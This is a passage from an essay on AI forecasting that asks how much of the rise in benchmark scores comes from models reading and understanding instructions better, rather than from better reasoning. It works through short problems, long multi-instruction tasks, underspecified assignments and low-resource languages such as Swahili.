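Mixed scores may matter little for forecasts now if the best models already understand nearly everything they read in English, since almost any further gain must then come from something other than better understanding. A model that understands 98% of a test's questions can gain at most two percentage points by understanding the rest.

For short, well-defined problems, the evidence mostly supports this. GPT-5's corrected score on school problems is so high that it can have lost very few points to misreading. GPT-5.4, at high effort, got more than 99% on both of Jiang and Zhai's wordings with up to 1,024 names. Scores on FrontierMath rose in a similar way to those on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have almost no words, so better reading probably doesn't explain the progress on FrontierMath.

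A more direct test would be to have mathematicians restate the FrontierMath problems that models still get wrong, without making the mathematics easier. If the scores hardly changed, researchers could rule out misreading as a major cause of the remaining errors.

The objection is weaker for long tasks. Suppose a week's work involves 20 instructions, and misunderstanding any one ruins the result. A model that understands each instruction 99% of the time understands all 20 only 82% of the time. If its understanding improves to 99.9% per instruction, that rises to 98%, and the share of tasks it completes goes up by a fifth without any improvement in reasoning. Real instructions aren't independent, and an agent can often notice a mistake and correct it, so the true effect may be smaller. But a model that almost never misunderstands a one-paragraph problem may be much more likely to misunderstand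 some part of a project, and forecasters increasingly use projects as their measure.

Real assignments also leave more unsaid. An employer who asks for a short summary of last month's sales expects the recipient to work out what counts as short and which sales matter. Working this out could be classed as language skill, knowledge of the workplace or reasoning about what the request means, depending on the definitions used. A model can fail at it even if it understands every sentence.

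The models at the start of a long trend read less well than current ones, so some of the rise in scores may come from better reading. This should have little effect on Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, which starts in September 2024, when the best models already read English well. The slower trend before it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and some of its 6 points a year may have come from better reading. In that case, reasoning improved even more slowly before 2024 than the index suggests, and the speed-up that followed was larger.

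The first invented example is still realistic for smaller models and for languages with little training text. Most of the rise in Swahili scores across Kang and colleagues' four Qwen3 models came from better understanding of the language, so a forecaster who extrapolated from those scores would mostly be forecasting how well the next model reads Swahili.
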